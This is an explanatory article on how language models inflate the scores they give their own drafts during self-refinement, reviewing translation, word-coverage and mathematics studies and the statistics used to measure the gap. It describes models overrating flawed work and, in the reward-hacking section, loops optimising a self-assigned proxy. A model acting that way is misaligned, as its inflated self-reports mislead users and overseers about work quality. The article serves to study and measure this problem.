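# Amplification of self-bias in language model self-refinement

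## Self-refinement and the inflation of self-assigned scores

In self-refinement, a language model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training). One pass of criticism and revision is a round, and the first draft counts as round 0. The method appeals mainly because it needs no human reviewer and no further training, but it also leaves the model to grade its own work. In experiments from 2024 onwards, those grades rose from round to round while the quality of the work, judged externally, stayed about the same.

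In one example of the pattern from *Pride and Prejudice*, a study of six language models by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence into English and then revised the translation twice. The reference translation includes the phrase "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". A human rater and GPT-4 each scored every version on a scale from 0 (no errors) down to −25, deducting one point for each minor error and five for each major error.

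| Round | GPT-4's translation of the spoken words | Verb of speech | Human score | GPT-4's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | added | −11 | −11 |
| 1 | "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | clarified | −12 | −10 |
| 2 | "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | elaborated | −11 | 0 |

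Every version reverses what happened: in the source, diabetic mice lost their diabetes, whereas in GPT-4's versions, healthy rats become ill. GPT-4 also mistakes "four", the animals' age in months, for the number of animals. Neither revision corrected either mistake. The revisions mostly changed the opening adverb and the verb of speech, replacing the correct "added" with "clarified" and then "elaborated". The human score was the same at the end as at the start, while GPT-4's own score rose to the top of the scale.

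Xu and colleagues chose this sentence as an illustration, and it is a tidier example than most. GPT-4 gave this first draft the same score as the human rater did, but on average it already overrated its first drafts.

### How the loop runs

The model writes a draft in response to one prompt and critiques it in response to a second. In the translation experiments, the second prompt contained the source sentence, the draft and three worked examples, but not the reference translation. The model had to list the errors in the draft, with the location, type and severity of each. Xu and colleagues converted this list into a score using the scoring scheme above, so GPT-4's zero for the last version of the mice sentence means that it listed no errors.

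A third prompt contains the source, the draft and the list of errors, and instructs the model to write a corrected version. The model then criticizes the new version using the critic's prompt again, and this criticism yields the version's self-score. Under the keep-if-higher rule, which Xu and colleagues used, the new version replaces the current draft for the next round only if its self-score is higher.

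In the mice sentence, this rule accepted a first revision that was slightly worse than the draft by the human count, because GPT-4's list of errors had become one point shorter. Once a draft has a self-score of 0, no later revision can beat it. Xu and colleagues ran their loops for up to ten rounds, but the sentence would still have described the rats as diabetic after eight more rounds.

Other versions of the loop differ in ways that matter for the scores. In *Self-Refine*, the best-known version, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) kept all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt, whereas Xu and colleagues showed the model only the latest ones. *Self-Refine* ran for at most four rounds and normally returned the last draft, whatever its score. It picked the draft with the highest self-score in only one task, inventing acronyms.

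The self-score in such a loop is a proxy for the quality of the text. The usual way to check it is to compare it with an outside score for the same draft, which can come from human raters, a metric that compares the draft with a reference text, or a program. The proxy is likely to fail because the model criticises the draft with only the knowledge it had when writing it. If it misreads a Yoruba phrase while translating, nothing in the second prompt supplies the right reading. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which their loop had failed to improve a program or a maths solution. The criticism proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of these cases and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. Only 6% came from a faulty revision after sound criticism. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

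Reward hacking occurs when a system increases its score on a proxy for a goal while its performance on the goal itself does not improve or gets worse. Researchers usually study it in training, where the proxy shapes a model's weights, but Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, pointed out that a self-refinement loop also optimises against an imperfect proxy, without changing the weights.

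### Large gains in dialogue, almost none in mathematics

The research on self-scores grew out of a disagreement about whether self-refinement works. Madaan and colleagues tried it on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The gains were very uneven:

- In dialogue, GPT-4's refined replies took 74.6% of the preference, against 25.4% for its unrefined ones.
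- In constrained generation, where the model has to work up to 30 given words into a text, GPT-4's coverage of the words rose from 15% to 45%.
- In grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy went from 92.9% to 93.1%.

GPT-4 both wrote and judged the replies behind the dialogue figure. The two percentages are also shares of a single vote, so a tie would be 50 to 50, and the "gain" of 49.2 points is a winning margin. Madaan and colleagues also judged 150 dialogue examples themselves, without knowing which replies had been refined. They chose the refined reply 47.6% of the time and the unrefined one 19.7% of the time, with no preference in the rest. This is decent evidence that refinement improved the replies, though by less than GPT-4's vote suggests.

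The criticism was almost useless in mathematics. ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of its own solutions, though it had solved only about 75% of the problems. If both figures describe the same problems, it must have approved at least three in four of its wrong answers. When Madaan and colleagues added a signal to the loop showing whether the current answer was wrong, GPT-3.5's gain rose from zero to 4.8 points.

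Later the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that self-correction made reasoning worse. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then revise it, for two rounds. On a sample of 200 grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after the first round and 89.0% after the second. Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop once a problem was solved, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. This shows the gain possible with a perfect judge, but someone who already has the correct answers has little need for the loop. Huang and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was right. On these problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected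 wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also offered more mundane reasons for the earlier successes. Some studies had used the correct answers to steer the loop, and others had started from a weak first prompt. In the constrained-generation task, Madaan and colleagues' first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all the required words, and the criticism then pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put that instruction into the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts scored 81.8 on coverage, well above the 67.0 that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Running the refinement prompts on these drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

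The models of 2023 and early 2024 are several generations old, but the disagreement has continued since. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a single round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and maths problems. Mean accuracy fell from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o. They had picked problem types on which older self-correction methods tend to fail, so these results may not hold for the average task. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B steadily lost accuracy over rounds, while a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving, but that model was also one of the worst affected of those tested. Both results measure accuracy and don't show how the models' self-scores changed.

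### Biased self-evaluation as an explanation

Xu and colleagues proposed that one fault could explain the conflicting results. They argued that if a model's evaluation of its own text is biased, the refinement loop amplifies the bias, and the model makes changes that only look like corrections. Refinement should then help only when a model can identify what is wrong with its draft. Huang and colleagues had already limited their claim to reasoning. They allowed that self-correction might well improve style or safety, because models judge those better than they judge a chain of deductions.

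The hypothesis fits ChatGPT's blanket approval of its maths solutions very well, but it fits the falling accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments less well. A model that abandons a correct answer has to find fault with a good draft, which is the opposite of overrating it, unless it overrates the replacement even more. The constrained-generation result can be explained without any bias, since a better first prompt was enough.

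A critic that adds five points to every score still ranks two drafts correctly, so uniform inflation does not affect the choice between them. Inflation distorts that choice when it varies and gives a revision a higher score than the previous draft, even though the revision is no better.

Xu and colleagues present the explanation as a discovery in their abstract but call it a hypothesis in their introduction. "Hypothesis" is more accurate, because they measured self-scores in translation, constrained generation and mathematics, but not in dialogue or in rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment. Those were the two tasks in which GPT-4 had gained most from Self-Refine.

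### Overrating, self-preference and growth over rounds

A model's overrating of its own draft, its preference for its own text over other people's, and the growth of either over rounds are distinct but easy to confuse. Suppose that two texts are each worth 6 out of 10, and that the model wrote one of them. If it gives both texts a 9, it overrates its own draft by three points but shows no preference for it. If it gives its own text a 5 and the other a 4, it prefers its own text while underrating it. And if the model's draft stays worth 6 through five rounds, a self-score that stays at 9 is a large but constant error, whereas one that climbs from 6 to 9 is a growing error.

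Xu and colleagues measured self-bias as the amount by which a model's scores for its own output exceed outside scores for that output on the same scale. Amplification is the growth of that amount from round 0 to a later round. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others.

Much of the confusion comes from the wording. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias by comparing two scores for the same text, without using text by any other author. But they define it as a model's tendency to "favor its own generation", which sounds like self-preference. A survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the wording and cites them for the finding that models favour their own outputs.

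Self-preference is also hard to establish. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers above other models' answers because they are better, and proposes comparing the judge's verdict on its own answers with a trusted outside verdict. This comparison doesn't rule out guessing, since a judge that cannot solve a problem will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore checked how often the same judge voted for another model's equally wrong answer. With that comparison, roughly half of the earlier self-preference results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

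A model can score papers leniently overall while showing little preference for its own. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI research agents scored 117 machine-written papers, including their own. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average. Kimi Code, the most lenient, gave every agent's papers higher scores than the other reviewers did but did not rank its own papers first.

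The right remedy depends on why the self-assigned scores are inflated. If the model favors its own text, having a different model of similar ability do the scoring should help. If the model can't detect the errors, a different model with the same blind spots will miss them too, so the new judge has to be more capable or better informed. It also matters whether the inflation grows. If it stays constant, scores from different rounds can still be compared fairly, but if it grows, a rising self-score is no evidence that the text has improved.

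## Measuring the gap between self-scores and outside scores

Because self-bias is the difference between a self-score and an outside score, any error in the outside score also distorts the measured bias. An outside score that is too low makes an accurate self-score look inflated, and one that is too high hides real inflation.

### Choosing the outside score

For translation, the most trusted outside score comes from human error annotation under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that grew out of two EU research projects. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) developed the scoring scheme that Xu and colleagues later used, in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read each segment (usually a sentence) in the context of its document, highlight the errors and label each one by type and severity. A major error is an actual mistake in translation or grammar and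 subtracts five points. A minor error is a smaller imperfection and subtracts one point, or a tenth of a point if it only concerns punctuation. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, and a segment too garbled to annotate counts as five major errors, so the lowest possible score is −25.

The weight of five is a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose five because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to distinguish translation systems. With this weight, a score of −5 can mean one reversed meaning or five clumsy phrases. Because of the floor, a revision that adds a sixth major error to a draft with five gets the same score as the draft.

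Human raters also differ in severity. In the 2021 ratings, each translator's average lay within about 20% of the group's for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of raters of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If an average rater would score a draft about −15, a rater 20% harsher would score it three points lower, and the difference would appear as self-bias in the model. The same person should therefore score a given item in every round, without knowing which round a draft comes from.

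The model and the human raters also need the same definitions of error severity. Xu and colleagues' prompt defines three levels. Critical errors block comprehension, major errors disrupt the flow of a text that is still understandable, and minor errors neither disrupt the flow nor hinder comprehension. Freitag and colleagues' raters had no critical level. Under the MQM instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), an error is major if it seriously changes the meaning. A fluent sentence in which healthy rats fall ill, as in GPT-4's translation from Yoruba, contains a major error by that standard, but someone who read the model's prompt literally could call it minor. The prompt's worked examples label mistranslations as major or critical, which probably limits the problem. Any remaining difference in definitions would still count as self-bias.

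Human annotation is slow and expensive, so Xu and colleagues used it only as a check. One graduate student annotated 50 Yoruba–English translations from round 0 and 50 from round 10 for each of three models. For everything else in translation, they used BLEURT, an automatic metric that estimates how similar a candidate text is to a reference text (Sellam, Das and Parikh, *BLEURT*, 2020). BLEURT feeds both texts to BERT, an older language model, which turns the pair into a vector $v$ (a list of numbers). A final layer computes the score $\hat{y} = Wv + b$. The last stage of training fits these scores to human ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, by minimising the squared difference between the two (*Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, 2020).

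*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked BLEURT-20, the version that Xu and colleagues used, fourth of 20 metrics, but the comparison covered translation from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English, all languages with plenty of text to train on. Automatic metrics are also better at ranking whole systems than single sentences. In the 2021 data, their average rank correlation with MQM for English–German was 0.64 for systems and 0.23 for segments, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So a BLEURT average over 100 drafts is far more reliable than the BLEURT score of any one of them.

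BLEURT never sees the source sentence. If a self-refinement step keeps the meaning but moves the wording further from the reference, BLEURT may lower the score although the translation is no worse, making self-bias seem to grow. The student's ratings only partly guard against this, because the student also compared the translations with the reference. Freitag and colleagues reported that most of the literature recommends judging a translation against its source, partly because a rater with a reference may penalise correct translations that differ from it. Someone repeating the measurement should have a bilingual rater score at least some of the drafts against the source.

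For constrained generation, Xu and colleagues used a program to score each text by strict string matching. A text scores 1 if it contains every required word and 0 otherwise, so a text with 29 of 30 words scores the same as one with none, and nonsense that contains all 30 scores 1.

The check is also not fully objective, because it can be stricter than the critic's prompt. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the required words include "remove" and "serve", and GPT-4's text has "removing" and "serving", which the string match counts as missing. The critic's prompt asks only whether the text covers the "concepts", and one of its worked examples accepts "thrown" for "throw". A critic that follows this example could reasonably accept "removing", and its leniency would then be counted as self-bias. GPT-4's text also lacks "item" and "pull" altogether, so it fails under either standard.

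For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. This score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, though the program has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning, so if a faulty derivation ends in the right answer and the critic correctly objects to a step, the comparison counts the critic as underrating the solution.

### Putting both scores on one scale

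When a program and a model both give pass/fail scores, we can subtract one from the other directly. But BLEURT scores run from roughly 0 to 1, while the model's self-scores run from −25 to 0. Xu and colleagues made them comparable with quantile mapping, a method from climate science that matches scores by rank. Linear rescaling would not work because it would turn a BLEURT score of 0.8 into −5, and the two do not correspond in human ratings.

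Suppose that five translations have both BLEURT scores and human scores. One sorts each column separately, from worst to best:

| Rank | BLEURT score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | −25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −11 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −6 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 |

A new draft with a BLEURT score of 0.62 has rank 3, so it receives −6. A draft with a score of 0.56 falls halfway between ranks 2 and 3, so it receives −8.5, which is halfway between −11 and −6. With thousands of translations, the same procedure uses percentiles instead of the five ranks.

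Quantile mapping sorts the BLEURT and human scores separately, so it ignores which human score belonged to which translation. It would produce an equally plausible spread of scores from a metric unrelated to quality. The mapping converts BLEURT scores to the human scale, but showing that BLEURT is accurate requires separate evidence.

The mapping also stretches some parts of the scale more than others. In the table, a rise of 0.01 in BLEURT adds 0.93 points between the two worst translations but only 0.22 between the two best. The mapping therefore preserves the order of individual drafts but can reverse the direction of a change in their average. If one draft improves from 0.71 to 0.80 and another slips from 0.50 to 0.47, the average BLEURT score rises by 0.03. After mapping, the first gains 2 points and the second loses 2.8, so the average falls by 0.4.

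Xu and colleagues fitted their mapping to 28,125 translations from the WMT22 competition that had both human and BLEURT scores. They do not name the languages, but the translations were probably all Chinese–English, because the number matches that test set. Freitag, Rei and colleagues report 1,875 annotated Chinese–English segments and 16 sets of translations. Setting aside one human translation as BLEURT's reference leaves 15 sets, and 15 times 1,875 is 28,125. However, Xu and colleagues applied the mapping to translations from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo.

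If so, most of the data came from much better translations than the ones they were measuring. Fourteen of the 15 sets averaged fewer than four error points per segment, so at most a little over a quarter of the segments in such a set can have 15 points or more, and the real share is probably far smaller. In the student's ratings, the Yoruba first drafts averaged between −15 and −22. The mapping was therefore used mainly in the part of the scale where it had the least data. The mapping also depends on a given BLEURT score meaning the same quality in every language pair, which nobody had checked for these four.

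Cannon, Sobie and Murdock (2015), in *Bias correction of GCM precipitation by quantile mapping*, say that quantile mapping is effective at removing past errors from climate models' simulated rainfall but can artificially distort projected trends. Amplification of self-bias is also a trend, so a mapping that gives reasonable averages at round 0 may still misestimate the change by round 10.

The best remedy is to have people rate a sample from the first and last rounds in the language concerned, and to compare their scores with the mapped ones. For Yoruba, the student's ratings, like BLEURT, showed no measurable improvement in quality. Xu and colleagues report no such ratings for the other three languages. Publishing the unmapped BLEURT averages next to the self-scores also helps. If the self-scores climb while raw BLEURT stays flat, readers can see the divergence without relying on the mapping,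 though they can't tell how large it is in points.

### Bias and distance skewness

With both scores on one scale, the scoring error for draft $i$ is its self-score $s_i$ minus its outside score $q_i$:

$$x_i = s_i - q_i$$

Bias is the average of these errors over $n$ drafts:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

A positive Bias means that the model overrates its drafts on average. Bias can range from −25 to 25 in translation and from −1 to 1 with pass/fail scores. Xu and colleagues write the self-score as an expected value because a model may score the same draft differently on different runs. In practice, one can score each draft several times and average the scores.

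The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the reported Bias can be checked. For GPT-4's first drafts from Yoruba, Xu and colleagues report averages of −6.92 and −15.0, which differ by 8.08, and a Bias of 8.06. The small mismatch is due to rounding. For Gemini's first drafts, they report averages of −8.92 and −17.3, which differ by 8.4, but a Bias of 9.62. They do not explain this discrepancy, but Gemini refused seven of the test sentences, so the two averages may cover different drafts.

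Large errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Xu and colleagues therefore added distance skewness, a measure of asymmetry that the statisticians Székely and Móri introduced in 2001. Around zero, its formula is

$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

$D$ is the sum of $|x_i - x_j|$ and $S$ is the sum of $|x_i + x_j|$, both over every ordered pair of drafts, including each draft paired with itself. If the errors are symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of $x_j$ doesn't change the total, so $D$ equals $S$ and dSkew is 0. If all errors are the same nonzero number, $D$ is 0 and dSkew is 1. If every error is zero, the fraction is undefined, and dSkew is defined to be 0.

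Three small sets of errors show how it works:

| Errors | Bias | Sum of differences | Sum of sums | dSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| −2, −2, −2, 6 | 0 | 48 | 72 | 1/3 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 256 | 1 |

For the second set, 6 differs from each of the three −2s by 8. Each of these pairs is counted in both orders, so the differences add up to 48. For the other sum, each pair of −2s gives 4, and so does each pair of −2 and 6. These six pairs add up to 24, or 48 when counted in both orders. The drafts paired with themselves add 4 + 4 + 4 + 12 = 24, for a total of 72. The result is 1 − 48/72, or 1/3. This model slightly underrates three drafts and badly overrates the fourth, and Bias alone would not show this.

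Distance skewness doesn't show the direction or size of a model's scoring errors. A model that underrates every draft by 8 points also gets a 1, and so does one that overrates every draft by a hundredth of a point. A value below 1 doesn't mean that some drafts were underrated, since overrating two drafts by 4 and 12 points gives 0.75. Distance skewness therefore needs to be read alongside Bias. When Gemini translated from Javanese, its distance skewness fell and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that Gemini at first underrated its translations, then came close to balance, and later overrated them. From the distance skewness alone, a reader might think that the scoring improved for a while and then returned to where it had started.

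Small samples also push distance skewness above zero. *On the Szekely-Mori Asymmetry Criterion Statistics for Binary Vectors with Independent Components* (Menshenin and Zubkov, 2008) restates a test that Székely and Móri built on the same sums. In the notation used here, the test statistic is the sum of sums minus the sum of differences, divided by twice the total size of the errors, $2\sum_i |x_i|$. In a large sample, a result of about 3.84 or more is evidence of asymmetry at the 5% level. The second set above gives (72 − 48)/24 = 1, which is exactly what symmetric errors give on average, so its distance skewness of 1/3 from four drafts is no evidence of asymmetry. With 50 drafts the distortion is small. If the errors are +5 or −5 with equal probability, distance skewness averages about 0.04.

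For pass/fail scores the second statistic is often redundant. Suppose that the model never fails a draft that the outside check passes. Each error is then 0 or 1, and if $k$ of the $n$ drafts have an error of 1, Bias is $k/n$. The sum of differences is $2k(n-k)$ and the sum of sums is $2kn$, so

$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{2k(n-k)}{2kn} = \frac{k}{n} = \text{Bias}$$

If the model also fails some good drafts, the two numbers differ, but both still depend only on the share of drafts wrongly passed, $p$, and the share wrongly failed, $u$:

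$$\text{Bias} = p - u \qquad \text{dSkew} = \frac{(p-u)^2}{p + u - 2pu}$$

If a model wrongly passes 30% of its outputs and wrongly fails 10%, Bias is 0.20 and distance skewness is about 0.12. Reporting the two percentages is clearer. When both statistics rise together in a chart for mathematics or word coverage, they usually reflect the same finding.

### Amplification and its confidence interval

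To compute amplification between round 0 and a later round $T$, one works out how much the error changed for each item, such as one source sentence or one maths problem, and then takes the average:

$$d_i = x_{i,T} - x_{i,0} \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

This equals the Bias at round $T$ minus the Bias at round 0 if both rounds cover the same items. An item with a refusal or unreadable output in either round therefore has to be dropped from both.

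The change in Bias across rounds is often easier to trust than its level. If the outside score is three points too low in every round, Bias is three points too high but amplification is unaffected. The same goes for a consistently harsh rater or a constant difference in definitions. Errors that vary by round still affect amplification. For example, BLEURT may score reworded text too low.

To judge whether the growth could be due to the choice of items, one needs a confidence interval. Take an invented sample of 50 translations, with these changes between round 0 and round 10:

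| Change in scoring error | Number of translations |
|---|---|
| −5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 |
| +5 | 15 |
| +10 | 12 |
| +20 | 8 |

The changes add up to 330, so the average is 6.6 points. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average, is 7.45. Dividing by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of 1.05. For 50 items, a 95% interval extends 2.01 standard errors to each side:

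$$6.6 \pm 2.01 \times 1.05 = 6.6 \pm 2.1$$

The interval runs from 4.5 to 8.7, well above zero, so a different sample of 50 similar sentences would very probably also show growth.

Pairing the rounds makes the interval narrower, because some sentences are hard to judge in every round and their errors largely cancel when one round is subtracted from the other. If the errors within each round had a standard deviation of 8, treating the two rounds as unrelated samples would give an interval from about 3.4 to 9.8 for the same data.

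Xu and colleagues describe the growth in the student's ratings as significant but report averages without intervals. For GPT-3.5, the averages imply growth of 2.3 points. If GPT-3.5's changes were as spread out as those in the invented sample, 50 translations would give a margin of 2.1 points, and the interval around the growth would barely exclude zero. At that spread, a margin of one point would require about 215 translations.

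This is still fewer than professional MQM studies may require. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reliably ranking ten translations of the same test set takes 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. But their Chinese–English machine systems all scored within one error point of each other, and an increase of six or seven points takes far fewer ratings to detect.

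The formula assumes that the items are independent. If several sentences come from the same document, their errors are likely to be related, so the interval should be computed by resampling whole documents. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the mapping or for the model's randomness, which might lead to different drafts if the loop ran again. Nor does it show what caused the growth. Under the keep-if-higher rule, the current draft's self-score can't fall, so random variation in scoring alone will push it upwards.

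### The ceiling problem

If a model already gives its first drafts nearly full marks, it has little room to inflate its scores, and its amplification will look small even if its judgement is poor. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT approved 94% of its own maths solutions, so that rate could have risen by at most six percentage points.

Xu and colleagues' results for Yoruba show the same effect. The table gives the average self-scores and how much of the possible rise each model used:

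| Model | Round 0 | Round 10 | Possible rise | Actual rise | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 99% |
| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | 6.92 | 6.40 | 92% |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | 8.92 | 8.20 | 92% |

GPT-3.5 was the least reliable critic of the three, even though it amplified its bias the least. The student gave GPT-3.5's first drafts an average of −22.2, while GPT-3.5 took off fewer than three points. Its scores were almost fully inflated before the first revision, so the inflation had little room to grow.

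The floor of the outside scale has a similar effect. Drafts that average −22.2 can lose at most 2.8 points, so even if every revision made them much worse, little of the damage would show. Both limits may make amplification look smaller than it is, and they affect weak models most.

Comparisons between models should therefore include the starting self-score and the share of the possible rise as well as the amplification. That share should come from the averages, as in the table, because a draft that starts at 0 has no room to rise, and calculating its share would mean dividing by zero. Leaving out such drafts creates a new error, because some of the remaining ones will have had unusually harsh scores at round 0 by chance, and their scores would tend to rise on a second scoring even if the text had not changed.

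A finer scale can help if it leaves high scores more room to rise. But a model that finds no errors in a bad translation will give it full marks on any scale, so its inflation will show up in the Bias at round 0 and hardly at all in the amplification.

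## How much the gap grows in translation, word coverage, mathematics and essays

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest measurements of self-bias over many rounds in *Perils of Self-Feedback*, a preprint later published as *Pride and Prejudice*. They ran the loop for ten rounds on 100 items per task, or 100 per language pair in translation. They tested six models on translation: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, and three models with downloadable weights (LLaMA-2, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE). They report word coverage and mathematics results only for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Pan and colleagues tested two models on one task, editing college application essays, but collected far more human ratings.

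### Translation

The models translated Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian sentences into English. The sentences came from Flores-200, a multilingual test set with reference translations. Xu and colleagues avoided language pairs such as Chinese–English because GPT-4 already translates those almost as well as people do, which leaves little for refinement to improve. That choice is reasonable, but it limits the results to languages the critic handles relatively poorly, and the gap may well be smaller in French or German.

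All six models overrated their translations relative to BLEURT, on average across the four languages, and the overrating grew over the rounds. GPT-3.5 and the three open models had a larger Bias than GPT-4 and Gemini. But GPT-4 and Gemini also kept raising the scores they gave their own translations, while the BLEURT scores hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues show these results only as curves. For the graduate student's check on Yoruba, they also give the averages:

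| Model | Human score, round 0 | Human score, round 10 | Self-score, round 0 | Self-score, round 10 | Gap, round 0 | Gap, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 | 8.4 | 17.6 |

GPT-4's gap grew by 6.5 points, 6.4 of which came from a rise in its own scores. Gemini's grew by 9.2 points, with 8.2 from a rise in its own scores and 1.0 from a fall in the human score. GPT-3.5's grew by 2.3 points, less than the others, because its self-scores started near the maximum.

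By round 10, GPT-4's average self-score was equivalent to one major error in every ten translations and no other errors. The student's average for the same round was equivalent to three major errors in every translation.

Xu and colleagues report a starting Bias of 9.62 for Gemini, which doesn't match its averages. With that figure, Gemini's gap grew by 8.0 points instead of 9.2, which is still a lot on a 25-point scale. They also give two values for Gemini's starting distance skewness, 0.455 and 0.355.

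The human check was limited. One student did all of it in six hours, so the 300 translations got at most 72 seconds each on average. With 50 translations per round, the student's average scores could easily miss a real improvement of a point or two, but they rule out one close to the 6.4 and 8.2 points by which GPT-4 and Gemini raised their own scores.

The scoring program could also have inflated the self-scores by reading garbled lists of errors as empty ones. Xu and colleagues had someone check the format of 1,200 lists, 100 from each model in the first round and 100 in the fifth. For every model except Gemini, at least 97% were in the right format. Gemini's share was 93% in both rounds because of the seven sentences it refused to handle. The share of badly formatted lists barely changed between the two rounds, so it can't explain the rise.

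Xu and colleagues scored the Yoruba translations with UniEval, an automatic metric that rates separate qualities of a text, and found that revision improved fluency and understandability for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The critic's prompt lists grammar, spelling and awkward style among the errors to look for, so a smoother translation does deserve a somewhat better self-score. But the student also marked errors by type and severity, and the totals hardly changed, so smoother wording can account for only a small part of the rise. GPT-4's revisions of the sentence about the diabetic mice, for example, read well but still get the medical facts backwards.

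### Word coverage

Self-refinement clearly improved results in constrained generation, where a text is complete only if it contains all of about 30 given words. GPT-3.5's share of complete texts rose from about 2% in the first drafts to about 20% by round 5. GPT-4 started at about 40%. The first prompt explicitly asked for exact matches of the words, so Huang and colleagues' objection about an incomplete first prompt is much weaker here.

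The models' estimates of their own coverage rose faster than the real figure. Real coverage levelled off after round 5 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5's Bias began to climb steeply at about that point.

In the early rounds, GPT-4 had a larger Bias than GPT-3.5 or Gemini, even though it was much better at the task. Xu and colleagues explain that GPT-4's texts were missing only a few words, which are hard to detect, while the weaker models left out so many that they were almost certain to detect some of the omissions.

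The same explanation covers part of the growth over rounds. Suppose that a critic notices each missing word with a probability of 70%. A text that lacks five words passes only if the critic overlooks all five, which happens about once in 400 times. A text that lacks one word passes three times in ten. If a text uses each of 30 words with probability $c$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{complete} = c^{30} \qquad \text{passed} = \bigl(1 - 0.7(1-c)\bigr)^{30}$$

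and the difference between the two is the Bias. Three values of $c$ give roughly the real coverage of GPT-3.5 at the start, GPT-3.5 at round 5 and GPT-4 at the start:

| Share of words used | Complete texts | Texts the critic passes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2% | 7% | 0.05 |
| 95% | 21% | 34% | 0.13 |
| 97% | 40% | 53% | 0.13 |

The critic is equally good in every row, yet its Bias more than doubles between the first row and the second. So a growing Bias on this task doesn't have to mean that the model became more lenient. Some growth is expected when texts improve from obviously incomplete to nearly complete. In the invented numbers, the tenfold increase in complete texts also takes only a rise from 88% to 95% of the words.

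The real growth was probably steeper than this model implies, because a loop fixes the missing words that the critic noticed and leaves the ones the critic overlooked, rather than removing errors at random. Once the critic replies that all words are covered, the loop has no complaint to act on. GPT-4 gave that reply about a draft that contained neither "item" nor "pull".

Some of the gap may also come from the program's stricter standard for word forms such as "removing". Xu and colleagues don't separate these cases from real oversights.

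Madaan and colleagues, who invented this harder version of the task, also found that the gains came early, with each round adding roughly half as much as the one before. Their coverage score, averaged over three models, rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. They didn't track the models' own estimates of how complete their texts were.

### Mathematics

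Xu and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways on 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset. In the published version's main experiment, the model evaluated its own solution, as in the other tasks. In the experiment described in the preprint, a vote replaced the self-evaluation. Bias grew over the rounds in both, but the two results mean quite different things.

In the voting version, the model first solves the problem once and then solves it ten more times. If the most common answer among the ten matches the current answer, the self-score is 1 and the answer stays. Otherwise, the self-score is 0 and the most common answer replaces the current one. The next round repeats this with ten new solutions.

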